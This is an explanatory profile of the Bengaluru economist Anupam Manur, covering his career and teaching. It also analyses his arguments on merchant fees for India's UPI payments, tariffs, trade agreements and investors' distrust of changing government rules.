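# Anupam Manur: economist at the Takshashila Institution, Bengaluru

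## Education, career and teaching

Anupam Manur is Professor of Economics at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank and public policy school in Bengaluru, in southern India. He is also Managing Editor of the journal *Indian Public Policy Review*. His current Takshashila staff profile, *Anupam Manur*, lists his research subjects as India's jobs crisis, digital payments, the "New World Order" and platform economics, the study of digital businesses that bring together two or more groups of users, such as buyers and sellers. His recent blog posts there cover related subjects. Several are about tariffs and trade agreements, one is about the choice of web browsers, and one is about fees on UPI (the Unified Payments Interface, India's system for instant transfers between bank accounts), which he wants merchants to pay.

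Takshashila is a non-profit without party ties. According to its own history, seven people founded it in mid-2009: Mukul Asher, Anantha Nageswaran, Nitin Pai, Niranjan Rajadhyaksha, Narayan Ramachandran, Anand Sampath and Sameer Wagle. On Think Tanks' directory entry, *takshashila institution*, lists only Pai and Ramachandran as founders and puts the staff at 45 in 2025, about average for an Indian think tank. Takshashila's students, according to the mission statement in its *Welcome to Takshashila*, are public servants, civil society leaders, professionals and citizens who want to be better informed.

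The Takshashila Institution is non-partisan but open about its commitments. Its mission statement lists freedom, openness and pluralism, and its founding history adds open markets and India's national interest. Much of what Manur argues in print, such as his case against price caps, is consistent with these values. However, he publishes those arguments under his own name, and their merit depends on the economics.

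### Career

Manur has a master's degree in International Business (Economics) from Lancaster University. He worked as a research associate at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore and then moved to Takshashila. An older Takshashila profile lists him as an Assistant Professor.

Manur has spoken publicly for the Takshashila Institution for more than a decade. In September 2015 the institution listed a talk he gave on the global economy at Christ University. Its January 2022 profile of him lists him as an Assistant Professor. He still held that post in 2024, when a newspaper interviewed him about a book he had co-written, and he later became a Professor.

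Manur's title has changed, but his older and current profiles describe the same teaching and curriculum responsibilities in nearly the same words. The current profile also mentions the journal and the book.

### Teaching

Manur teaches economic reasoning and macroeconomics in all of Takshashila's public policy programmes. Economic reasoning means working out how people and firms respond when a price, a tax or a rule changes, and what they give up in doing so. Policy students need it to judge a particular measure, such as a cap on fares. Macroeconomics deals with the economy as a whole, including growth, inflation, employment, the government's budget and the exchange rate, and students need it to judge whether the country can afford a series of such measures. Manur also designs the curriculum for the institution's educational programmes.

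The school's two core programmes are the Graduate Certificate in Public Policy and the Post Graduate Programme in Public Policy. The menu of the Takshashila Institution's *Our Research* lists their lengths as 12 and 48 weeks respectively. The charity platform Give says in *The Takshashila Institution* that the programmes are for people who want careers in public policy, public affairs and governance. It also lists a graduate certificate in liberal arts, executive programmes and a course for would-be civic leaders.

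The Takshashila Institution runs shorter "capsule" courses, each on a single subject and lasting a few weeks. Its 2027 calendar includes a five-week course on the politics and policy of AI, from 24 April to 22 May, which covers how political and economic interests shape the technology, how states govern it and how its use might spread through India.

Some students enrol without planning to work in government or policy. Khyati Pathak, an IT consultant who had turned to art, completed the 12-week certificate and drew a five-page cartoon summary of the course. She sent it to Manur and his colleague Pranay Kotasthane, who both teach at the school, and the three developed the idea into a book.

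### *We, the Citizens* and the journal

*We, the Citizens: Strengthening the Indian Republic*, by Pathak, Manur and Kotasthane, is a graphic introduction to public policy. Penguin's page for the book lists it as 240 pages long and published in February 2024. It starts with questions a school pupil might ask, such as what a republic is and how markets work, then explains how the Indian state, the market and society affect one another and the reader's life. Penguin markets it to readers of all ages.

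Pathak described the method of *We, the Citizens* in an interview with The Hindu. Three characters who stand for ordinary citizens talk to each other, and the drawings often elaborate a single plain sentence. All the examples are Indian. One chapter draws on a film trick in which the Tamil star Rajinikanth splits a bullet to deal with two villains. The book argues that governments try the same trick when they expect one policy to meet many objectives, and that they often meet none of them. Economists usually trace the underlying point to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who showed that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many policy tools.

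In an interview published in a general election year, Manur told The Hindu that India needed such a book because the country lacks an informed debate on basic issues that affect people's daily lives. "Politics is often centred around personalities and rhetoric," he said.

*Indian Public Policy Review* has a more specialised readership. It is a peer-reviewed, open-access journal that publishes work on economics, public policy and strategy every two months. As Managing Editor, Manur handles other people's scholarship, so the journal's articles do not indicate his own opinions.

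He has also edited three books for the Takshashila Institution Press. He contributed to the institution's *Distance from Delhi*, a collection of essays on geopolitics, economics and public policy edited by Sarah Farooqui. The contributors, most of whom made their names at a small institution 1,700 kilometres south of Delhi, present their distance from the centre of India's policy debate as an advantage.

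### Columns and interviews

According to his profile, Manur has published articles in outlets including the Hindustan Times, Mint, the Financial Express, The Hindu, NDTV, Scroll, the Deccan Herald, Bloomberg Quint and the Times of India.

Manur's 2016 columns already resemble his later ones in manner. NDTV's *Anupam Manur* lists three from that year. In June, two days before the British referendum on leaving the European Union, he called Brexit a "ludicrous proposition" but urged governments everywhere to prepare for it. The column ran under a headline suggesting that Brexit might turn out well for India. In October he discussed a press release on India's weak job creation. He accepted that the rate of new jobs was falling, but told readers to be sceptical of the release's projections and policy advice.

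The December column was about demonetisation, the Indian government's sudden withdrawal of its two highest-value banknotes the month before, which ministers had presented as a way to fight untaxed "black money". Manur objected that cancelling banknotes can reduce the stock of unaccounted cash that people already hold, but does not affect the flow of new unaccounted income that builders, traders and others generate every month. Within a few years, he argued, the country would have as much black money as before. This is a strong argument, but only about how long the measure's effect would last.

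Manur has also long been interested in competition. In an article for Scroll, he welcomed a fine of 63 billion rupees (6,300 crore) that the Competition Commission of India had imposed on ten cement companies for fixing prices. In another, he opposed a proposal to cap cinema ticket prices at 120 rupees in Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru. A committee had recommended the cap among several measures to encourage films in Kannada, the state's main language. Manur argued that the cap would stifle the industry it was meant to revive. The two positions are consistent, since he wants the state to police price-fixing by firms but not to set prices itself.

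In November 2018 Manur wrote an article on how to regulate internet platforms without breaking them, which is listed on AsiaGlobal Online's page about him. The same month, the Hindi daily Dainik Bhaskar ran his column on prohibition, which the Takshashila Institution summarised as an account of prohibition's "disastrous consequences". He also moderated a session on digitisation and financial inclusion that month at a world congress of savings and retail banks in Delhi.

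Manur remains a regular columnist. The Takshashila Institution lists eight opinion articles by him from late November 2025 to the beginning of June 2026: four in the Times of India, three in the Indian Express and one in the Deccan Herald. He co-wrote two of them, one on Pakistan's turn to cryptocurrency and one on why India, a large maker of medicines, is falling behind in developing new ones. The others include pieces on jet fuel, tax and the Strait of Hormuz. In December 2025, after a breakdown at the airline IndiGo, he wrote that passengers would have to keep flying with it because they had hardly any alternative.

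Reporters ask him to comment on much the same subjects. His topics in 2020, according to the Takshashila Institution's log of his appearances, included the antitrust case against the online retailers Amazon and Flipkart and calls to boycott Chinese goods. In August 2023 alone, he spoke to the Straits Times about India's restrictions on laptop imports, to the Times of India about social security for gig workers, and to Arab News about how Indian onion policy affects the Arab world. Arab News sought his comment three more times in the summer of 2025, and the American broadcaster NPR quoted him that July.

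A newspaper column has room for a position and the main reason for it, but seldom for the data, and a quotation in a news story has even less room. When Manur has made an argument at greater length, the longer version deserves more weight than the headline.

### Two ideas behind the arguments

Much of Manur's writing on payments, tariffs and regulation depends on two concepts from introductory economics that are easy to get slightly wrong.

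Incidence refers to who ends up bearing the cost of a tax, fee or rule, regardless of who formally pays it. Suppose a tea stall sells tea for 20 rupees a cup, and the city starts charging the owner 2 rupees per cup. If the regulars will pay almost anything for their tea, the price rises to nearly 22 rupees and they bear the tax. If they would readily switch to a juice stand across the road, the owner has to keep the price near 20 rupees and bears the tax herself.

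Usually the two sides share the burden, and whichever side can less easily go elsewhere takes more of it. For a small tax in a competitive market there is a formula:

buyers' share = responsiveness of supply ÷ (responsiveness of supply + responsiveness of demand)

Responsiveness here means the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by one per cent (economists call it elasticity). If a one per cent rise in price makes customers buy one per cent less tea and makes stalls willing to sell three per cent more, buyers bear 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or three quarters, of the tax. The price of tea rises to 21.50 rupees, and the owner keeps 19.50 after tax. The result would be the same if the city collected the 2 rupees from customers, because the price on the board would fall to 19.50 and they would pay 21.50 in all.

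Rules also have an incidence. A cap on cinema ticket prices costs the government nothing and appears to benefit the audience, but theatres and film-makers are the first to lose the revenue it removes. If they respond by making fewer films, the audience bears some of the cost too.

An externality is a benefit or cost of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. For example, a shopkeeper might pay 300 rupees a month for electricity to light a lamp over her door. The lamp brings her 200 rupees' worth of extra evening trade and is worth another 150 rupees to the people who walk home along the lane. The total benefit of 350 rupees exceeds the cost, but she switches the lamp off because only 200 of the 350 comes to her. When an externality is harmful, such as smoke from a diesel generator, people do too much of the activity that causes it.

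This is the standard economic case for a subsidy, but advocates of subsidies tend to forget that it has a limit. Paying the shopkeeper a little over 100 rupees a month is enough to keep the lamp lit. The neighbours, who gain 150, could pay that and still benefit. At 500 rupees a month, the lamp would be no brighter, and they would be paying her far more than the light is worth to them.

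## Should merchants pay for UPI?

A customer pays a shop through UPI by scanning the shop's QR code with a phone app such as PhonePe or Google Pay, typing in the amount and confirming it with a PIN. The app sends the instruction to the customer's bank through the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI. That bank debits the customer, and the shop's bank credits the shop within seconds, without the app ever holding the money.

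Indians made 24.72 billion UPI payments in November 2026, worth 31.13 lakh crore rupees (31.13 trillion), according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). Most payments are small. In the first half of 2026 the average was 1,297 rupees, and UPI made up 86.7% of India's payments by number but only 9.6% by value, according to central bank figures in Prokerala's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026).

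When a customer pays by card, the merchant pays for processing through the merchant discount rate (MDR), a percentage of the payment that goes to the banks and firms handling it. At 2%, a shop that sells a 5,000-rupee phone by card receives 4,900 rupees. If the customer uses UPI, the shop receives the full 5,000. The Finance Act of 2019 removed MDR on UPI and on RuPay, India's domestic debit card, from January 2020, and the government later introduced incentive payments to banks and payment firms, as Outlook Business explains.

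### Manur's case for a fee

Around June 2026, Manur argued in a Takshashila blog post, *Introduce MDR and Make UPI Sustainable*, that UPI could not keep relying on government funding. He wrote that banks and payment firms need roughly 10,000 crore rupees a year to maintain and expand the system, and the government allocated 1,500 crore in the financial year to March 2025. He linked the shortfall to six major outages in the previous year, one of which lasted five hours, and to fraud losses of more than 1,000 crore a year, which he expects AI-powered scams to increase. He also blamed the zero merchant discount rate (MDR) for the dominance of PhonePe and Google Pay, which together handle 83% of UPI payments, arguing that no challenger can build a business on a service that earns nothing.

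He proposes an MDR of about 0.3% for large merchants and zero for small ones. Large merchants already pay up to 2% on cards, so he does not expect the charge to burden them greatly.

The funding gap is the strongest part of Manur's argument. The post does not show that lack of money caused the outages, and the fraud losses come to about 3 rupees in every 100,000 that pass through UPI. Manur also wrote that the government's allocation was declining, but it had already started rising. A reader's article in ThePrint gives 437 crore rupees for one year and 2,196 crore in the 2026-27 budget. Even the larger figure is only about a fifth of what Manur says the system needs.

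Manur does not calculate how much trade the fee would have to cover, so the arithmetic below is not his. A 0.3% fee would have to apply to about 33 lakh crore rupees of payments to raise 10,000 crore (10,000 crore ÷ 0.003). That is about 11% of the 300 lakh crore that he gives as UPI's annual total. The economist Ajit Ranade puts the industry's annual cost at 20,000 crore. Raising that much would require charging the fee on about 67 lakh crore of payments, or 22% of the total.

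Both shares look modest, but much of UPI's total is transfers between individuals, which nobody proposes to charge. R S Sharma, a former head of India's identity-number authority, estimates that a 0.3% fee on all merchant payments would cost 27,000 crore a year, according to Business Today's *UPI should remain free* (2026). That implies merchant payments of about 90 lakh crore. Vinod Rai's *Free or Fee-Based UPI?* cites a Reuters figure that payments above 2,000 rupees make up about 67% of merchant payments by value, which would be about 60 lakh crore. A 0.3% fee on those payments would raise 18,000 crore before any exemption for small merchants, well above Manur's figure and somewhat below Ranade's.

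### Ranade's defence and Manur's reply

In *Does the Best Case for Free UPI Hold*, Manur (2026) calls Ranade's defence of zero MDR the most serious he has read. As Manur summarises it, Ranade regards UPI as infrastructure that benefits many people besides the buyer and the seller. It teaches people to use digital services and leaves records that help tax collection. It also puts pressure on telecom operators to improve coverage, because a weak signal now stops a shopkeeper from getting paid. Zero MDR mattered because it made UPI feel like cash, which costs nothing at the till. More than 85% of merchant payments are small, such as 20 rupees for tea. Printing, moving and guarding cash also costs money. Ranade would therefore keep UPI free and repay the industry from the central bank's annual dividend to the government. His figure of 20,000 crore is about 7% of that dividend, and he would tie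 the payments to audited costs and efficiency standards.

Manur first replies that Ranade conflates the UPI protocol with the transactions made on it. He considers the protocol, the common rules that let any bank's customer pay any other's, a public good that the state should fund for ever. One person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. A transaction, however, uses server capacity, fraud checks and staff time, and a bank can refuse to process it. Manur likens the protocol to the internet's basic rules, which are free, and transactions to bandwidth, which has to be paid for.

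The distinction is sound, but it does not justify a percentage fee. A payment of 100,000 rupees takes hardly more computing than a payment of 100, so merchants who paid for what they used would pay a small flat fee on every transaction, including small ones. A percentage fee on large payments needs a different justification. One is that fraud losses rise with the amount. Another is that a large merchant is less likely than a tea stall to give up UPI over a small charge, though this reason is mainly about who can bear the cost rather than who causes it.

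His second reply is that an externality justifies a subsidy equal to the benefit to others, which is seldom the whole cost of the service. Manur argues that this benefit comes mostly when a new user or shop joins. A price of zero may have made sense at 5 billion transactions a year, when many users were giving up cash for the first time. At 240 billion, most of the subsidy goes to repeat payments by people who switched long ago. This is his best argument, but neither economist measures the benefit. Shreeti (2022), in a paper on payment charges, called the choice between merchant and consumer incentives an empirical question. She wrote that answering it would require a large amount of data on fees, rewards and turnover to estimate how merchants and consumers respond to price.

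Manur objects to funding UPI from the dividend because the government has already budgeted the money for other uses, and because the amount varies with exchange-rate gains and interest rates. The second objection is weaker, because if UPI needs 7% of the dividend, the dividend could fall by 90% and still cover it.

### The 2026 law and the postponed fee

By the time of this exchange, Parliament had amended Section 10A of the Payment and Settlement Systems Act, the clause that banned MDR on UPI. The Finance Minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, introduced the bill on 4 August 2026, and Parliament passed it within days. The amendment lets the government decide by notification which payments must stay free, but does not itself impose a charge.

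In *Zero MDR for UPI no More (Maybe?)*, Manur (2026) welcomed the change but did not want the government to fix the rate. "Prices set by notification are prices set by lobbying," he wrote, and he expected politicians to revisit those prices before every election. He preferred to exempt small merchants, small payments and transfers between individuals, and to let payment firms compete on price for the rest.

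In mid-September the Finance Ministry and NPCI fixed the rate anyway, announcing an MDR of 0.4% on merchant payments above 2,000 rupees from 15 October, with a ceiling of 300 rupees per payment. The Hitavada's *UPI payments above Rs 2,000 to attract 0.4% fee from Oct 15* (2026) lists exceptions for railways, telecom, insurance, fuel and farm inputs, which would pay a flat 5 rupees per payment above the threshold, and for investments, which would pay 0.02%. Merchants who receive up to 100,000 rupees a month through UPI QR codes would pay nothing, according to Rediff's *Government Introduces Charges On Large UPI Merchant Payments, Ends Zero-MDR Regime* (2026).

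The exceptions cost a lot of revenue. The five flat-fee sectors account for roughly 46% of the value of merchant payments. If nearly all of that is in payments above 2,000 rupees, the full 0.4% would apply to only about a fifth of merchant value. On the rough figures above, the percentage fee would then raise about 7,600 crore rupees a year, less than Manur thinks UPI needs. The 300-rupee ceiling would reduce that revenue further.

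Opposition politicians called the fee a tax on consumers. This was awkward because Parliament's finance committee had pressed for a tiered MDR. Five members of the opposition Congress party were present when the committee adopted its report, and the minutes record no dissent, according to Prokerala's *5 Congress MPs, including P Chidambaram, supported MDR framework for UPI* (2026).

On 13 October, two days before the fee was due to start, NPCI postponed it until "immediately post Diwali", citing the festive season, as The Hitavada's *MDR on UPI transactions deferred No new date announced* (2026) reported. Diwali fell in early November, but on 1 December Punjabi Jagran reported that there was still no start date, though an announcement was possible soon. The amendment has passed, but merchants still pay nothing. Before the postponement, Business Standard's *Festival breather* (2026) had mentioned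 1 January as a possible date, along with a wider exemption for businesses with an annual turnover of up to 4 million rupees. Manur had warned that elections would influence an official price, though the reason NPCI gave for this delay was the festive season.

### Would merchants go back to cash?

Manur thinks few merchants would switch to cash to avoid a UPI fee. The rules forbid them to add the fee to a customer's bill, so customers would have no reason to switch unless merchants pushed them to. Merchants who take large payments already accept cards at a fee of about 2%, and he argues that if a payment fee could drive them to cash, card fees would already have done so.

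A ban on surcharges does not determine who bears the fee, however. In September the government was considering how to monitor merchants so that they did not pass it on, according to Business Standard's *Govt considers mechanism to check pass-through of MDR to customers* (2026). The government can check bills for a separate charge, but as Rai points out, it cannot control how every business works a new cost into its prices. If a shop raises all its prices slightly to cover the fee, customers who pay cash bear it too. The sums are small, at most 40 rupees on a sale of 10,000.

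The comparison with cards is convincing for a supermarket or an airline, but less so for a hardware shop that has never taken cards and whose only alternative to UPI is cash. A shop that receives 5,000 rupees a day by QR code takes about 150,000 a month. That is too much to qualify for the September exemption, though few people would call the shop a large merchant. Manur's own proposal would probably spare it the fee.

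Merchants can also avoid the fee without switching to cash, which would reduce UPI's revenue but not its number of users. A payment of 2,000 rupees is free and a payment of 2,001 costs the merchant 8 rupees, so a shopkeeper might ask a customer to pay a bill of 3,900 in two parts. The shopkeeper could also take the money in a personal account, since transfers between individuals stay free.

So far there is hardly any evidence of how people will respond to the fee. Kawale (2026), in *UPI Usage Holds Firm Despite MDR Backlash*, reported that UPI handled an average of 802 million payments a day in September, against 792 million in the same period of August. The announcement evidently did not drive customers away, but merchants, who would have to react to the fee, had not yet paid it.

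### The comparison with Brazil

Manur's main example is Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. By his figures, it has charged merchants from the start, at an average of about 0.22%, and its volume grew by 26% last year. This is good evidence that a payment system can charge merchants a small fee and still grow fast.

Brazil's experience is weaker evidence about what would happen if India introduced a charge. Indian merchants have had a free service for almost seven years, whereas Brazilian merchants never had one. Manur himself expects people who are used to paying nothing to resent a charge. The growth figure also doesn't show how fast Pix would have grown without the fee.

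In his first post Manur wrote that Brazil "does exactly this", meaning that it charges large merchants a modest fee and small ones nothing. In August he gave a different reason for admiring Pix, that price competition among the firms that sign up merchants keeps its fee low. India's planned rate of 0.4% is nearly twice the Brazilian average and was not set by competition. Pix is therefore better evidence for the policy Manur wants than for the one India has announced.

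### Two apps and a cap on their share

Manur's last reply to Ranade is about competition. If UPI earns nothing, only companies that can afford to lose money on payments to help their other businesses can offer it nationwide. Alphabet, which owns Google Pay, and Walmart, the main owner of PhonePe, can do that, but an Indian start-up would struggle to.

NPCI has tried to limit the two leading apps with a rule that no app may handle more than 30% of UPI payments by number, measured over the preceding three months. *Protecting UPI, a jewel among Indian fintech innovations*, a paper from the government think tank NITI Aayog, traces the rule to a fear that network effects and an early start would let a few apps take over. NPCI proposed the cap in November 2020 and has repeatedly put off enforcing it, most recently until the end of December 2026, according to Electronic Payments International.

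Manur calls the cap "deeply flawed" and "misconceived", and he has also written against it in the Hindustan Times. His two posts do not explain the objection, but it follows readily from his diagnosis. A cap takes customers away from the leading apps without helping rivals earn money from them. It would also be very disruptive, because two apps with 83% of the market could keep at most 60% between them. Nearly a quarter of all UPI payments, more than 5 billion a month at November's volume, would have to move to apps that customers had not chosen.

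Manur wrote in August that revenue is necessary for competition but not sufficient, and that the firms best placed to reach large merchants today are the incumbents. NPCI's plan for sharing the fee supports his view. The app receives 20% of it, or 4 rupees on a payment of 5,000, while the customer's bank receives 40%. Challengers would finally earn something from the fee, but PhonePe and Google Pay would receive 83% of the apps' income if their share of large payments is the same as their share of all payments. Manur would also let rival operators compete with UPI itself, and would require firms that charge to publish their failure rates and pay penalties for downtime.

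### Paying for UPI from public funds

Sharma makes the best argument against Manur. He accepts that UPI needs money but wants the state to provide it more reliably, through a transparent formula that funds UPI from the savings it creates. He notes that the central bank spends 5,000 to 6,400 crore rupees a year on printing notes, but India still spends that money, and only the printing that UPI makes unnecessary counts as a saving. His warning about small payments, 86% of which are below 500 rupees, applies to a fee on every merchant payment, which Manur never proposed. The September plan leaves those small payments free.

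Still, a formula would remove one of Manur's complaints, that UPI depends on an allocation ministers can cut from year to year. His remaining objection would be about fairness and opportunity cost. As Rai points out, the case for spending public money is obvious when it lets a street vendor take 50 rupees by phone, but much weaker when it covers a large corporation's payments.

Which side is right depends a good deal on how much money is needed to keep UPI free, and the participants disagree about the amount. Srivastava (2026), in *A Small UPI Fee Could Carry a Large Economic Cost*, estimates it at only 2,000 to 2,500 crore rupees a year, at most a quarter of Manur's figure and an eighth of Ranade's. The three may not be counting the same things, since Manur includes expansion and Ranade includes the whole industry's costs. If Srivastava is right, the 2026-27 budget already roughly covers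 the cost and there is little need for a fee, but if Ranade is right, even 0.3% on every large merchant payment would fall short. The audit that Ranade proposes as a condition of public funding would be just as useful for setting Manur's fee.

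## Tariffs, regulation and the credibility of the Indian state

Manur does not want ministers to set the fee on UPI payments, and he objects to many of the Indian state's other interventions in markets. He made the general case against such intervention in two blog posts in the summer of 2026, one on what tariffs and regulations cost Indian manufacturers and the other on why investors distrust the government's promises.

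### A tax on Indian manufacturers

In *The Tax We Levy On Ourselves*, Manur (2026) begins with who bears a tariff, which is a tax on imports. Foreign producers bear part of it because they receive less for their goods, and domestic consumers bear the rest by paying more. Domestic producers gain, and the government collects some revenue. He therefore treats a tariff as a transfer to people inside the country.

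In Manur's example, a tariff on Chinese T-shirts makes them more expensive without making Indian ones cheaper. To put numbers on this, suppose a Chinese shirt reaches India at 300 rupees and an Indian one costs 350 to make. A 20% tariff raises the Chinese price to 360, so the Indian firm can sell at 355. The buyer pays 55 rupees more than before, but only 5 of that is profit for the Indian firm and the other 50 covers its higher costs, so calling this a "transfer" overstates what the firm gains. In Nairobi or Rotterdam, the export markets Manur mentions, the Chinese shirt still costs about 300 and the Indian firm cannot compete.

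Manur then argues that Indian producers and consumers bear the costs of Indian regulation, while foreign competitors bear none of them. In most Indian states, a firm that wants to build a factory on farmland needs a certificate to change the land's use. Many states forbid it to lease the land instead, and ceilings limit how much land one person may own. Once a firm hires more than ten people, it comes under a new body of labour law. Indian firms also bear these costs when they compete in export markets. Manur calls this a tariff "with the sign reversed", because prices rise but no industry receives the money. He sees no beneficiaries except officials who can exploit their power to grant or refuse a certificate.

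That is too strong, because some labour laws protect workers from dangerous machines, and land-use controls can protect a factory's neighbours from its smoke, an externality. Manur needs only the weaker claim that these rules do more harm than good, but he does not weigh the harms and benefits of any of them.

In the most original step of his argument, Manur explains how such rules make temporary protection permanent, which he considers a fair summary of Indian industrial policy since independence. Suppose that 60 of the Indian shirt's 350 rupees come from these rules. Without them, the shirt would cost 290 rupees and could beat the Chinese shirt at home and abroad with no tariff. As long as the rules last, the firm needs a tariff of about 17% just to break even.

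The history is more encouraging, because protection did end for many industries and the country did better afterwards. Krishna recounts in *India: Trade Agreements as Trade Strategy?* that trade in goods had fallen below 10% of India's GDP under the old controls, and growth averaged just over 3% a year from 1965 to 1980. Governments opened the economy in the early 1990s, and growth exceeded 8% in the 2000s. The same governments also abolished much industrial licensing, so the improvement cannot be credited to tariff cuts alone, but Manur recommends doing both.

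Economic theory also supports Manur's view on which policy tool to use. Amitrajeet Batabyal wrote in BasisPoint Insight in August 2026 that tariffs can improve welfare when they correct distortions that domestic policy cannot. India's land and labour rules are domestic policy, so the government can change them directly.

### Twelve per cent or sixteen?

Manur puts India's weighted average tariff at around 12%, well above those of most of its trading partners. *India's unfinished reform agenda* (Gupta 2026) puts the average at 16.2%, compared with 7.5% for China.

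Gupta's figure is a simple average, which counts every product equally. Manur's figure weights each tariff by the value of the imports it applies to. Suppose a country imports oil worth 90 crore rupees at a duty of 5% and cars worth 10 crore at 75%. The simple average is 40%. The government collects 4.5 crore on the oil and 7.5 crore on the cars, or 12 crore on imports of 100 crore, so the weighted average is 12%. If it then raised the duty on cars enough to stop car imports, the weighted average would fall to 5%, although the country would be more protected. Weighted averages tend to understate protection for this reason, and Manur used the figure less favourable to his case.

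He adds that a substantial share of the 12% falls on intermediate goods, the materials and parts that Indian exporters have to buy. If a shirt contains 100 rupees' worth of imported cloth, a 12% duty adds 12 rupees to its cost, whether it is sold in Nairobi or Bengaluru. Gupta also thinks India cannot raise its exports while its tariffs stay so high.

### Protection with conditions

India's chief economic adviser, V Anantha Nageswaran, one of Takshashila's founders, disagrees with Manur about protection. In *Chief Economic Advisor Dr V Anantha Nageswaran* (Tandon and Yadav, 2026), an interview for the magazine Swarajya, he argues that industrial policy is indispensable, but that firms should be protected only for a time and in return for higher productivity and exports. South Korea ran such a system in the 1960s and 1970s, giving cheap credit to firms that met export targets.

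The export condition is a good answer to the T-shirt example. An Indian tariff cannot help a firm sell shirts in Nairobi, so the firm's sales there are a fair test of whether it has become more efficient.

Conditional protection works only if firms believe the government will withdraw it when they fail. Manur's other post lists several cases in which Indian governments gave in to pressure, and a firm that expects ministers to relent has little reason to improve. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, good industrial policy requires policymakers to keep adjusting it to performance, but investors may see each adjustment as one more change of rules. Publishing the tests firms must meet and an end date for each tariff in advance would help with both problems.

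Manur's post doesn't consider that people who lose their jobs to imports when tariffs are cut may not soon find others. The political economist Robert Wade points out that the standard case for free trade assumes full employment. That is a big assumption in India, given the jobs crisis that Manur studies. This risk is a reason to cut tariffs gradually and to begin with duties on inputs, because cheaper materials help the factories that use them, even if domestic suppliers lose.

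### Tariffs as bargaining chips

Manur would lower India's tariffs "whether or not anyone reciprocates", because Indian manufacturers benefit either way. The usual objection is that cutting tariffs unilaterally leaves a country with less to offer when it negotiates.

India's 2025 trade agreement with Britain supports the objection. *India-UK sign FTA* (2025), an unsigned Takshashila Institution post that Manur's staff page lists as his, welcomed the deal. Britain exempted 99% of Indian exports from tariffs, and India cut its average tariff on British goods from 15% to 3%. India's main concessions were on alcohol and cars, and it could offer them only because it taxed those goods heavily. According to Takshashila Institution's *Anupam Manur quoted in Arab News*, Manur said the deal would add $34 billion to trade between the two countries within a decade, an increase of more than 60%. Those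 figures imply total trade of about $90 billion, so the deal alone would not meet the 2030 target of $120 billion cited in the post.

Manur's own account of Europe also supports the objectors' case. In *The EU-US Trade Deal (Truce?)*, Manur (2026) calls the deal lopsided. The European Union dropped its tariffs on American industrial goods to zero, while the United States kept tariffs of up to 15% on most European goods. He writes that Europe gave up nearly everything it had, but that its industrial tariffs were already low.

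Despite India's own high tariffs, the United States imposed a 25% penalty in August 2025 for India's purchases of Russian oil, on top of a 25% tariff. Manur said there was "speculation" that the penalty was a negotiating tactic (Takshashila Institution, *Anupam Manur quoted in Arab News*). A week earlier, he had said that some Indians always regarded the United States as their country's most natural ally, but that it kept threatening India with sanctions that did not suit India's interests (Takshashila Institution, *Anupam Manur quoted in NPR*, 2025).

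The speculation looks right in hindsight. An interim agreement in February 2026 cut the American tariff from 50% to 18% (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years. WITA, an American trade association, calculates that this is more than double India's recent rate. Then, on 20 February, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the deal, weeks after India "gave in", as the news site The Quint put it. The two governments were still working out the details, which left India in an unexpectedly strong position, according to ISAS, a research institute in Singapore.

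The Week (2026) reported that most Indian goods have faced an extra 10% American tariff since July 2026, at the same rate as the temporary surcharge it replaced but under a different law, while steel, aluminium and some car parts face 25 to 50%. RIS, a Delhi think tank, attributes India's place in the 10% group to its ban on imports made with forced labour, which India had notified ten days earlier. India's promises had brought the rate down to 18%. A court ruling then lowered it to 10% and the import ban helped keep it there, and neither required India to give up a tariff.

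India could also still bargain after a unilateral cut. Its commitments at the World Trade Organization only set ceilings, which on many goods are well above the tariffs it charges, so it could offer trading partners a binding promise not to raise the lower tariffs again. Manur does not discuss this in his post, but his worries about credibility make it important, because a government that cuts tariffs by decree can reverse the cuts the same way. Gupta wants similar cuts but would make them partly by joining trade blocs, to show commitment. Cuts made that way apply only to imports from members, so an Indian factory that buys parts from China, which has no free trade agreement with India, would gain little from a deal with Britain. Cutting tariffs for everyone and then binding the lower rates at the World Trade Organization would deal with both problems.

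The post on the British deal praised it as a model of negotiation without deadlines or threats. But the two countries had aimed to finish by Diwali 2022. Abhijit Das, a trade specialist, told The Core that they were lucky to miss that date, because the delay let them reassess their positions. According to Palit and Tanwar's *India-United Kingdom FTA* (2025), the talks lasted more than three years, and both governments sped them up from February 2025.

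India's agreement with the European Union fits the model less well, although the post expressed hope that it would follow the British example. *Trade, Power and Pragmatism* (Sen, 2026) describes how the negotiations began about 20 years ago and stalled until 2025. The two sides reached a deal in January 2026, which the Lowy Institute believes American tariffs clearly hastened. The institute also notes that India won exemptions for its most sensitive farm products in its recent deals. The post's prediction that farming would be a sticking point with Europe was correct.

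An older commentary on Takshashila's website, *The Fallout of US Tariffs*, warned that American protectionism would weaken defence ties with India and leave room for Chinese investors. Manur's name appears beside it, but the site often shows the name of whoever posted an item, so the piece is poor evidence of his views.

### Trade deficits

Manur's post on the European deal also rejects the claim that it will correct the trade imbalance across the Atlantic. He argues that trade imbalances come from saving and investment. In simplified form:

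exports − imports = national saving − investment

If Americans produce goods and services worth 100 dollars and spend 104, they must get the other 4 dollars' worth from abroad and borrow to pay for it. A tariff makes imports more expensive, but the gap remains unless Americans save more or invest less. The Maxwell School's *Mitra Speaks With Turbulence Podcast About Tariffs, Global Trade and India* (2026) reports that the economist Devashish Mitra makes the same point about tariffs and trade balances.

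This is right about America's total deficit, but a tariff could still shrink the deficit with Europe. If it leads Americans to buy Mexican cars instead of German ones, the deficit with Europe shrinks and the one with Mexico grows. Manur has a stronger case when he calls the deal a temporary truce. It expires in 2029, leaves American tariffs of 50% on steel and aluminium in place, and does not settle the dispute over Europe's digital rules and taxes. He also expects the 15% tariff mainly to draw European carmakers to build in America.

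### Why investors fear a change of rules

In *India's Credible Commitment Crisis*, Manur (2026) argues that the greatest cost of investing in India is knowing that any rule can change tomorrow. He writes that the state rarely treats a market outcome as final. Investors therefore judge the state as a whole, and a government that overrides prices elsewhere cannot earn a reputation for restraint in capital markets.

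Suppose an investor needs a factory to earn 10 crore rupees a year, and it would earn 12 crore under today's rules. If the investor sees a one in three chance that a new rule will cut this to 3 crore, the expected income is 9 crore (two thirds of 12 plus one third of 3). The investor doesn't build it, and the country loses the factory even if the government would never have changed the rule.

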